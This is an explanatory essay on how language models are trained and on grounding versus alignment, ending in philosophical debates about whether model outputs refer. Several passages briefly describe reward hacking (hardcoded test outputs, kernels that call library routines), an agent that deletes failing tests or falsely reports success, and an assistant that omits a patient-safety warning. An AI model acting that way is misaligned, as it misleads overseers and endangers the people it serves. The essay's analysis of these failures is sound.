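# Grounding and alignment as distinct problems: how a language model's outputs relate to the world and to human goals

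## How a language model is trained and used

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to follow. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have had considerable further training. They go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. A failure of grounding occurs when a model's statements don't match the facts, and a failure of alignment occurs when its actions serve aims that its makers and users never had. The way developers build these systems helps explain why the two problems are separate. Developers begin with pretraining, which fits the model's predictions to a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent.

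### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, a fixed program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the examples of "apple", which is a single token, and "unbelievable", which is split into "un", "believ" and "able". Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in a large model. The model passes the vectors for the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes these steps in full. To write, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A page of prose takes several hundred draws.

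The probabilities come from training. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and suppose for simplicity that each city's name is one token. The training software hides the last word and has the model predict it. A half-trained model might do as follows (the figures are invented):

| Candidate for the gap | Probability before the adjustment | Probability after it |
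|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| all other tokens together | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The software now compares the prediction with the actual next word in the document. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. The error is 1.20 for a probability of 0.30 and would be zero for a probability of 1. The software then adjusts each of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers used in its calculations, by a tiny amount in the direction that reduces the error. When the model runs on the same sentence again, it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.32, and the error falls to 1.14. Nobody has to mark the answer as right or wrong because, as *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) points out, natural language already contains the correct next words.

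One adjustment has very little effect, but pretraining repeats it at every position in an enormous number of documents. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives "more than 10 trillion" tokens of text, which includes some material from later training.

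If the document had been a careless travel blog with the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the software would have made the same kind of adjustment in favour of "Sydney". Suppose 70 percent of the documents with this sentence say Canberra, 30 percent say Sydney, and nothing else in them indicates which city comes next. A model then gets the lowest average error (0.61) by giving the two cities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A model that put 0.99 on Canberra and 0.01 on Sydney would be more accurate about geography but have more than twice the error (1.39). *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states the general result that the target of pretraining is the frequency with which each token follows a given text in the training data. Usually the surrounding text does help indicate which city comes next. "Canberra" is much more probable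 in a passage that reads like an atlas than in one that reads like a blog, and a good predictor reflects the difference.

The pretraining objective rewards likely text, so it favors true statements only to the extent that the training documents are true, and it takes no account of the reader's purposes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) makes the latter point by contrasting predicting the next token on a web page with the objective "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) adds that web text contains much that people would not want an assistant to imitate, including falsehoods, and that the pretraining objective still rewards imitating it. How much this explains the false statements of finished assistants is a further question, because they have also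 been through post-training.

### Internal states and probes

Each layer of a language model produces intermediate results between the input vectors and the output probabilities. Together, these numbers are the model's internal state while it processes a text. They carry no labels, so researchers find out what information they hold by training a probe, a small classifier or formula that reads some fact off the internal state. They collect internal states for many inputs for which the fact is already known, fit the probe to those, and then test it on other inputs. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this with nearly 40,000 names of places around the world. They ran each name through Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, and fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in its internal state to the place's latitude and longitude. With the largest version of the model,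 the probe accounted for 91 percent of the variation in location among places not used in the fitting. For points within New York City, the figure was only 36 percent.

A successful probe shows that a model's internal state contains certain information, but not that the model uses it, as Gurnee and Tegmark themselves warn. To test that, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes too. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) combines a probe with this kind of test in a toy experiment. Andreas generated a small encyclopedia by three types of author: one held a certain set of propositions true, another held a different set true, and the third held everything in both sets true, contradictions included. No article was labeled with its author's type. After training a small language model on 10,000 of these articles, he could read the type off its internal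 state with 98 percent accuracy from the fifth token of an article. When he started the model from the average internal state for articles by one type of author, 89 percent of the propositions it generated were of that type.

True statements are often likely ones, so a probe that seems to separate true statements from false ones may instead be separating likely statements from unlikely ones. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes truth from likelihood by using one set of examples for plausible text and others for factual truth.

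### From text predictor to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training changes this with comparatively little data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion, less than one percent as many.

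Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the classic training method in 2022 to turn GPT-3, a pure text predictor, into InstructGPT. Current systems still use most of the method's parts, and this version is the easiest to follow. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

1. *Example answers.* Contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to continue each prompt with the answer. This is still next-token prediction, on text that people wrote for the purpose.
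2. *Human rankings.* For about 33,000 prompts the model produced several answers, between four and nine at a time, and contractors put them in order from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise verdicts that one answer is better than another.
3. *A reward model.* The team trained a second model to take in a prompt and an answer and put out a single number, the reward.
4. *Reinforcement learning.* The main model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the software adjusted the main model so that answers with high scores became more probable.

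Human judgement is slow and expensive, and a training run needs scores for a vast number of answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the reward model as a way to get these scores with much less direct human input. The team fitted it to the rankings much as pretraining fits a model to documents. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, a one-point lead means 73 percent, and a two-point lead means 88 percent. When the reward model gave the contractors' actual choice a low probability, the software adjusted the reward model's parameters to raise it. In the last step, the team also subtracted a penalty from the score when the main model drifted far from the version that had learned from example answers. Without a safeguard like this, training can push a model towards answers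 that score well because of a flaw in the reward model.

This kind of reinforcement learning is the best-known form of preference training. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained this way, to those of plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

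The reward is a rough measure, though. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73 percent of the time, and reward models were about 70 percent accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose rankings they had not been trained on. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Because a reward model predicts approval, it would learn to score confident wrong answers highly if the contractors liked them.

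Some newer recipes don't use people to compare answers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs by rule for the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The preferred answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a smaller model in the same family with 0.6 billion. They trained the main model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model. This improved its reasoning, even though further imitation of the stronger model's answers had made Olmo 3 worse. Because no one judged the individual pairs, the "preference" in the data amounts to an assumption that the bigger model's answer is better.

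### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a short program can score the model's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner. In the training of Olmo 3, a mathematical answer scored 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the team ran the model's program on unit tests, which are small checks of whether a known input produces the right output.

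Scores like these take little computation, and the same answer always gets the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that a program that checks whether tests pass "can't be flattered", but concedes that such checks mostly can't measure open-ended helpfulness. For ordinary conversation, Ettinger and colleagues therefore had another language model grade each answer between 0 and 1. In a variant described in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the grading model checks whether the answer meets each criterion on a list.

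Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their models. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 learned through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training.

An automatic check can catch only the errors that its tests cover. For example, a test might give a sorting program the list 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. A program that always prints "1, 2, 3" would pass and earn the full reward. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for. *TritonRL* (2025) reports a real case in which models were supposed to write their own kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, but called ready-made library routines instead and still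 passed the tests.

### From answering to acting

The model itself only produces text. In current products, a surrounding program that engineers call the harness lets some of that text take effect. Liu gives the most popular definition of an agent as "model + harness". The harness works in a loop. When the model's output contains a request in a set format, such as a request for a literature search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then continues. The same loop lets the model run code, open web pages, and read or change files on the user's computer. The harness can also store notes for later use, divide a job among several copies of the model, and keep the process going until it reaches a goal.

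Underneath, the model still does what it did before, which is to compute probabilities for the next token from the text in front of it. But that text can now include things which were never in the training data, such as this morning's news or the error message from a program that the model wrote a minute ago. This can make a real difference to accuracy. Liu describes a problem in algebra on which GPT-5.5 Pro, through its ordinary web interface, gave a wrong proof. GPT-5.5 inside a harness called Rethlas reached a correct one in 44 minutes. Rethlas can search a library of mathematical statements, and it sends every draft to a separate checking run that sees nothing of how the draft came about. (The comparison comes from the circle of people who built the harness, and it is a single problem.)

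Mistakes also do more harm when a model can act. A chatbot's false statement has no effect until somebody believes it, but an agent may base fifty further steps on one, and some of those steps may delete files or send messages. The person who set the task often sees only the final report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from a scientific meeting in May 2026, lists the growing use and abilities of autonomous agents among the key developments of the past year.

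A programmer asks an agent to repair a faulty program and report back, and the agent reports that all the tests now pass. The report may be false because two tests still fail, or it may be true because the agent deleted the two tests that were failing. The programmer has reason to complain either way. A false report raises the question of whether what the model says fits the world, while deleting the tests raises the question of whether what the model does serves what people wanted.

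## Grounding and alignment defined and told apart

Researchers use both "grounding" and "alignment" for several different relations, so two people can agree that a model has failed but disagree about whether the problem is grounding or alignment. For example, a hospital might give its nurses a language model that can search the hospital's documents. A nurse types "What is the maximum dose of paracetamol?" and the model answers "4 grams", which is the usual limit for most adults over 24 hours.

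### The senses of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five senses of "grounding" in cognitive science and AI research. One of them, referential grounding, is the relation that makes a word or an internal state be about something in particular. The word "Paris" and a street map of Paris, for example, are about the same city. A nurse who reads "paracetamol" in a model's output takes it to name a certain drug because English speakers use the word that way. It is a separate and disputed question whether anything inside the model is also about the drug, independently of a reader's interpretation. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models do achieve reference.

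Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements. A nurse's idea of paracetamol may include white tablets and the feel of pushing them out of a foil strip, but a model trained only on text has had no such experience. It does have relational grounding, which connects words to other words. "Paracetamol" is associated with "painkiller", "fever" and its American name "acetaminophen", and pretraining fits a model to these kinds of patterns.

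Communicative grounding, also known as conversational grounding, is the work two speakers do to establish that they understand each other. Answering the nurse's question takes some of it, because "maximum dose" could mean the most a patient may take at once (usually 1 gram for an adult) or in a day. A human colleague might ask which she meant. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, speakers can attach the same words to different things, so they have to agree on what they are talking about.

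Epistemic grounding connects a system's output to a store of information. The classic example is MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that suggested diagnoses of blood infections by searching a collection of facts and rules. An assistant that looks up the hospital's drug protocol does something similar. Some researchers regard a model's parameters as a kind of knowledge base, since a model can answer many factual questions without looking anything up.

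Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding can explain how a model's words could have a meaning of their own. Linking the word "paracetamol" to a mental picture of a tablet doesn't explain this, because it leaves open what makes the picture a picture of that tablet. Linking the word to a database entry doesn't explain it either, because the entry is also made of words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts this part of the analysis, though he argues that the problem of how models could refer remains unsolved. When Coelho Mollo and Millière introduced the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in 2026, they added that a system can have internal states that are about things without having a mind or understanding language.

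Truth isn't one of the five senses of grounding. A sentence can refer successfully and still be false. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false because "Sydney" refers to Sydney, which isn't the capital. Factual grounding is therefore a further relation, which a statement has when it is true or backed by evidence. People can check it without first deciding whether the model's internal states refer to anything. The nurse's ordinary reading of "4 grams" determines what the answer is about, and a pharmacist can then say whether it is right.

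Engineers often use "grounded" in a narrower sense, for an answer that a supplied document supports. An answer can have this source support and still be false. Suppose a misprint in the hospital's protocol gives the daily maximum for paracetamol as 8 grams, and the assistant retrieves the page and answers "8 grams". A check for source support would pass this answer, although it is false and dangerous. The same check would reject the correct answer, "4 grams", because the protocol contradicts it. Source support is useful mainly because it is easier to test than truth, since a program can compare an answer with a page but can't compare it with the drug's effects on the liver.

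### The meanings of alignment

Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives the narrowest of the common definitions of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called this property "intent alignment". He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned in Christiano's sense, which covers motives and not knowledge or ability.

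Christiano applies this even to mistakes about what the employer wants. If an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes the employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned. It is trying to get "whatever my employer wants", which philosophers call the de dicto reading of its aim. Only the particular thing it is trying to get, the de re reading, is wrong. A false belief about what a person wants is thus a mistake about the world, like a false belief about paracetamol, because the person is part of the world.

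Under this definition, a system that always tries to do what its users want but always misjudges what that is would be perfectly aligned, and it could do a great deal of harm. Christiano accepts this because he thinks the problems he leaves out are less urgent and probably need different techniques. He also calls his definition "extremely imprecise". Nobody has a settled way to tell what an AI system is "trying" to do. He argues that we can't infer it from the training objective, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people don't try to maximise it. He finds "what the operator wants" even harder to define.

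Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, addresses the second of these difficulties. He notes that earlier writers had variously asked for machines that follow our desires, values or intentions, as though these were the same. He distinguishes six possible targets for alignment and finds a problem with each.

| Target | What the system does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take me too literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched should turn to gold |
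| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or intend harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows that I prefer | People choose things that hurt them, and people with few opportunities learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational and informed person can still want to harm others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | What benefits me, such as theft, may wrong somebody else |
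| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about which values, and about who should choose them |

Gabriel favours the last target, partly because moral principles can combine the others. A principle might let people direct a system as they wish so long as they don't harm anyone else. He thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, and he doesn't think developers must first discover the true moral theory. *Position* (2024), a paper on how people and AI systems adapt to each other, uses the same list and also chooses values.

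The choice of target matters for preference training. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about these but aren't what a system should ultimately serve. A contractor who ranks a confident answer above a hesitant one may not value confidence more than truth.

Some people object to the word "alignment" itself. Grietzer, in a 2024 essay for the AI Objectives Institute, complains that it runs together at least six problems:

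- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making their reasoning intelligible to people
- making them good at tasks as specified
- protecting human agency
- teaching them a human utility function (a numerical scale of how much people want each outcome)
- bringing about good long-term results for society

According to Grietzer, many mainstream researchers use "alignment" to mean the third of these, reliability at specified tasks, while researchers worried about takeover regard work on it as ordinary product improvement. The choice of definition affects how alignment differs from grounding. If alignment means reliability at tasks, an assistant that repeats the protocol's misprint is misaligned, because its task was to give the right dose, and every other factual error would also count as an alignment failure. In Christiano's sense, the assistant may be entirely aligned.

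Honesty is a further source of confusion. Many developers describe their goal as an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls this formula underspecified, and places helpfulness with utility, harmlessness with norms, and honesty somewhere between the two. The formula reasonably makes honesty part of alignment, because honesty is the match between what a model states and its own best internal answer. An assistant that states 8 grams is honest if the misprint led it to 8 grams as its best internal answer, but dishonest if its best internal answer is 4 grams. The nurse would read the same false sentence in both cases, so a researcher needs some evidence of the model's internal answer to tell them apart.

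### The shopper and the detective

An example from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) illustrates the difference between the two relations. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If "butter" is on the shopper's list but he has put margarine in his trolley, the mistake is in what he did, and he corrects it by changing the contents of the trolley. If the detective has written "butter" when the trolley holds margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective corrects that instead. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), calls this difference by its modern name, "direction of fit". Anscombe herself distinguished mistakes in judgement from mistakes in performance. Frost (2012), in a dissertation that builds on this distinction,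 notes that philosophers usually understand it in terms of direction of fit.

A model's statements should fit the facts, as the detective's record should fit the trolley, while an agent's actions should fit what people want, as the trolley should fit the shopper's list. The comparison shows which side should change when the two don't match. If the programmer's agent reports that all the tests pass when two still fail, it should correct its report and go on with the repair. If it deletes the two failing tests instead, it makes the report true by changing the world. This is like the detective wrongly writing "butter" and then slipping a packet of butter into the shopper's trolley, which makes the record accurate but leaves the shopper with something he never asked for.

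The analogy breaks down in several places. A shopper who means to buy butter but picks up margarine by accident has a trolley that doesn't match his list. Christiano would still call him aligned, though clumsy, because alignment in his sense depends on whether the shopper is trying to follow the list. The trolley shows only whether he succeeded.

A shopper can also read his list, but nobody has written down everything a user wants. Like a detective, a system has to work out much of it from instructions, behaviour and context before it can serve the user's wishes, and its conclusions are claims about the world that can be true or false. Gabriel also objects that the list itself may be bad. A shopper can perfectly follow a list of bomb ingredients, but someone who wants AI to serve moral values would not call that a success.

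Language models raise a particular difficulty because the same words can both make a claim and give advice. The answer "4 grams" is a claim about paracetamol that is either true or false. It is also advice to a nurse who is about to treat a patient, and it may serve her purposes well or badly.

*Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’* (2010) points out that Anscombe uses the shopping list for a different purpose, to introduce practical knowledge, which is the knowledge people have of what they are doing without observing themselves. She wanted to correct the assumption that knowledge always follows the facts. Her example isn't evidence that language models have anything like an intention.

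### One question, four assistants

Suppose now that the nurse's patient has severe liver disease, which can make the ordinary limit for paracetamol unsafe. The assistant has the patient's record open. It may have the correct protocol or the misprinted one. Its aim may be the safe treatment that the hospital wants, or it may be to close queries quickly, because its developers rewarded it during training for each query closed. This gives four combinations:

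| | Accurate about the usual limit | Inaccurate about the usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Well aimed (at safe treatment) | "The usual maximum is 4 grams a day. This patient has liver disease, so ask the pharmacist first." | "The usual maximum is 8 grams a day. This patient has liver disease, so ask the pharmacist first." |
| Badly aimed (at closing the query) | "The usual maximum is 4 grams a day." | "The usual maximum is 8 grams a day." |

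Here the columns concern factual grounding and the rows concern alignment in Christiano's sense. The assistant at the bottom left says only what is true, but it leaves out the warning because a warning tends to bring another question, and the nurse may give her patient too much. The assistant at the top right gives a dangerously wrong figure, but its warning sends the nurse to a pharmacist, who will probably catch the mistake. So neither the assistant's accuracy nor its aim alone determines how safe the patient is.

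The answer alone doesn't always show which combination produced it. If the assistant had never received the patient's record, a well-aimed version would also have answered "4 grams" without mentioning the liver, because it wouldn't have known about the problem. To learn about the assistant's aim, someone would have to look at other cases, such as those where it plainly has the record and a warning would keep the query open.

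Whether an assistant is "badly aimed" also depends on whose wishes count. If the hospital's managers wanted queries closed whatever the consequences, the assistants in the bottom row would be aligned with the managers and misaligned with the nurse and her patient. Gabriel raises this question of whose values to follow, and accurate information about drugs can't answer it. The table also doesn't cover misunderstandings. If the nurse had been asking about a single dose, "4 grams a day" would still be true, but it wouldn't answer her question.

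### The Boeing 737 MAX

Some writers on AI safety have used two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX jets as a real example of an "aligned system" that killed people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

MCAS is flight-control software that Boeing added because the new model handled differently from earlier 737s when its nose was high. If the measured angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash that the left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The plane had a second sensor on the right, but MCAS was designed to use only one at a time. It repeatedly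 pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. Boeing's pilot manuals had not described the system.

Taken on its own, MCAS resembles the well-aimed assistant with the misprinted protocol. It performed the function its designers had given it, and its commands were faithful to their source, but that source was an incorrect sensor reading.

How well the comparison holds depends on what counts as part of the system. If the sensor does, then the system as a whole failed to do what its designers intended. The hospital case has the same ambiguity, since one could count the misprinted protocol as part of the assistant. Sensors fail, and Boeing's engineers chose a design in which one failed sensor could set off the software, so the false reading wasn't just bad luck.

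A more basic reason for caution is that MCAS followed a fixed rule and had no representation of what its designers wanted. Saying that it was "trying" to serve them adds little to saying that it worked as designed, and the same is true of a thermostat. The crashes show that a machine can carry out its intended function and kill people because its information is false, but they can't show whether a system that learns its behaviour in training will end up with the aims its developers intended.

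### Independent, but perhaps not separable

Here, a system is accurate in a given case if the relevant statements it makes or relies on are true, and aligned if it is trying to do what the relevant people want. The independence claim is that a system can have either property without the other. One possible case of each kind is enough to establish this, and the top right and bottom left of the hospital table provide them. Grietzer makes a related point about knowledge of values, that understanding what people value is different from caring about it.

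The independence claim is that either failure can occur without the other, which is compatible with a strong statistical link between them. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 50 are inaccurate and 40 are badly aimed (the figures are invented). If the failures were unrelated, we would expect about 2 answers to have both. If 30 do, the link is very strong, perhaps because an assistant that aims to close queries doesn't look things up. But 20 answers are still inaccurate and well aimed, and 10 are accurate and badly aimed, so the independence claim holds.

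The independence claim applies only to particular errors in systems that are right about much else. Christiano observes that if an assistant can't recognise its operator or communicate with them, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned. A system that got everything wrong would have no usable idea of the people it was supposed to serve.

Separability is a stronger claim than independence. If the two problems are separable, developers can solve one without affecting the other, so one team could make a model accurate while another worked on its aims. Independence doesn't guarantee this. For example, high blood pressure and diabetes can each occur without the other, but some drugs that lower blood pressure also raise blood sugar.

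Gabriel examines a similar step within alignment, the "simple thesis" that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values they like. He doubts it because the technical method may restrict the choice of values. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a total reward, which suits moral theories that also maximise a total, such as utilitarianism. It is less clear how reinforcement learning could teach respect for rights, which forbid doing certain things to a person even when doing them would raise the total. Grietzer questions the same assumption because a goal that is easy to specify under one training method may be hard to specify under another.

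In the hospital case, the two repairs can be made separately because the misprint is in a document outside the model. A clerk can correct it without changing the assistant's aims. The repairs are harder to separate if the figure of 8 grams comes from the model's own parameters. The developers might then train the model further on correct answers, which would change some of the parameters that also produce the rest of its behaviour. Preference training makes the separation even harder. If contractors like an answer for both its correct figure and its reassuring tone, the reward model's single score rewards both together.

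## Can a model trained on text refer to the world?

A pharmacist can check the answer "4 grams" without knowing whether any internal state of the assistant is about paracetamol. Philosophers and AI researchers have disagreed since before language models existed about whether a machine's internal states can be about things in the world. Sceptics point out that a model trained only on text has processed the word "paracetamol" many times but has had no contact with the drug. Their opponents reply that most people also learned what they know about uranium from words.

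### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the question its usual form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad described a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads the learner only to more Chinese characters, never to the things they refer to, such as a horse or a bowl of rice.

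Harnad thought the AI programs of his day were stuck in the same way. They manipulated discrete symbols by explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. Such a program could derive "Rex is an animal" from "Rex is a dog" with nothing connecting "dog" to dogs. Its programmers and users supplied the meaning. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how a system's symbols could have meaning without an outside interpreter. Harnad has since suggested that about 1,000 words grounded directly in experience would be enough for a learner to get the rest of a dictionary from definitions, but a learner who has only the dictionary has no grounded words to start from.

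A language model computes with vectors, which are less arbitrary than hand-written symbols. Training puts the vector for "dog" near the vector for "puppy" because the two words occur in similar contexts. But nearness is still a relation between vectors, so Coelho Mollo and Millière see a new form of the old grounding problem, which they call the vector grounding problem.

Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) contains the best-known argument that language models can't solve the grounding problem. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Bender and Koller expected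 the octopus to be found out when someone asked for help with an unfamiliar object, such as a catapult for coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models often answer this kind of question plausibly, so they retell the story with castaways who never notice the switch. The sceptic can accept this change, because even if every reply is useful, the word "coconut" still seems to mean something only to the people who read it.

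The sceptical argument has three premises:

- Training on text gives a model information only about how words relate to other words.
- Relations between words don't connect any of those words to things in the world.
- Nothing else about the model supplies the missing connection.

If this is right, a model's words are about things only because people interpret them that way, just as a horse-shaped cloud is about horses only because people see a horse in it. Most critics accept that relations between words aren't enough for reference, but argue that text contains more than those relations.

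### Does meaning need a speaker's intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a different argument for the sceptical conclusion. They claim that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever uses them has the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something caught in a window, believes it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. But her sentence is false only if "bat" meant the animal, so her intention must have helped to fix the meaning, even though nobody around her could reasonably have guessed it. The speaker's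 intention also matters for "Malik is quite tall". If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, the sentence is true when the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false when the comparison is with people in general.

Many words are less ambiguous than "bat", so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a general argument. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could use the same marks and sounds. Conventions give them meaning, but something has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking, within limits, since she can't expect an audience in Toronto to think of a car. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that when a model produces the sentence, nothing determines which variety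 it is in, so the sentence has no meaning.

The bat example shows that a hearer's interpretation can't fully determine what a word means, but it is less clear that only an intention could supply the rest. A model's vector for "bat" depends on the surrounding text, so the model's internal state differs between a passage about caves and one about cricket. If one of those states is about the animal, it might determine what the word means in the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a user could then misread a model, much as people misread each other.

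Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have intentions, partly on the grounds that training on text gives a model no information about the things words refer to. That claim is hard to reconcile with Gurnee and Tegmark's probe, which recovered the locations of places from a model's internal states. A model can have information about where Paris is without intending to talk about Paris, so models may still lack intentions, but a lack of information can't be the reason.

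The conclusion also matters less in practice than the paper's title suggests. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. For example, a nurse could learn the right dose from a model's sentence even if the sentence were, strictly speaking, meaningless.

### Reference borrowed from other people

Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), argue that a model's words can refer by appealing to externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. They use an example from Saul Kripke. Many people believe only one thing about the mathematician Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, and they are wrong, because Dedekind discovered them first. These people still refer to Peano when they say "Peano", because they learned the name from teachers and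 books, which got it from earlier speakers, in a chain that leads back to him. A language model's use of "Peano" comes from the same chain through its training data. If ants happened to trace the letters P-E-A-N-O in sand, no such history would connect the marks to anyone.

Names are the easiest case for this theory. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept it for a narrow class of expressions but warn against drawing general conclusions about reference in language models. They make the same criticism of Coelho Mollo and Millière. Philosophers often imagine a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Our word "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, and Mandelkern and Linzen say this is because H2O figures in the word's history. Ostertag (2025) denies that a word's history generally grounds what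 it refers to. An explanation of why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ may leave open what makes the word refer at all.

Another difficulty is deference. In Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from. If models have no intentions, they can't do this. Ostertag observes that some philosophers drop the requirement. If they are right, he says, nothing prevents a model's words from referring, but he calls this "a big if".

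Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves describe a case of borrowing. Sita overhears "A bat is stuck in the window" without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck there. Her word means whatever the first speaker's word meant. They think people rarely use ambiguous words in this way. An externalist could say that a model always does, but the model's "bat" comes from many earlier uses, some about animals and some about cricket. Borrowing alone doesn't determine which of these uses a given output follows, so the externalist would also need to look at the text around the word or at what happens inside the model.

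Gubelmann's *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024) denies that the grounding problem arises for language models. He traces the problem to the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is manipulating symbols in an inner language. Anyone who accepts this theory has to explain what gives the symbols their meaning. Gubelmann sees no good reason to believe that language models have such an inner language. He thinks the meaning of words in a natural language lies in the norms for using them, so a system that follows the norms for "paracetamol" doesn't need a further link to the drug.

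This answer will satisfy people who share his view of meaning. A sceptic can reply that the norms for "paracetamol" include applying the word to the right tablets, which a text-only model can't do. An engineer with no interest in theories of meaning may still want to know whether some state inside the model carries information about the drug.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give the sceptic more. They say that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by using material that people have already grounded. In their formal framework, a person with a question, labelled h, can consult reliable writing and draw a set of propositions from it, P_human(h). The same person can put the question to a model and interpret its output, which gives another set, P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

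P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything the reader takes from the answer is also something a well-informed person could have taken from the writing. If the question is about Australia's capital, "Canberra" passes and "Sydney" fails.

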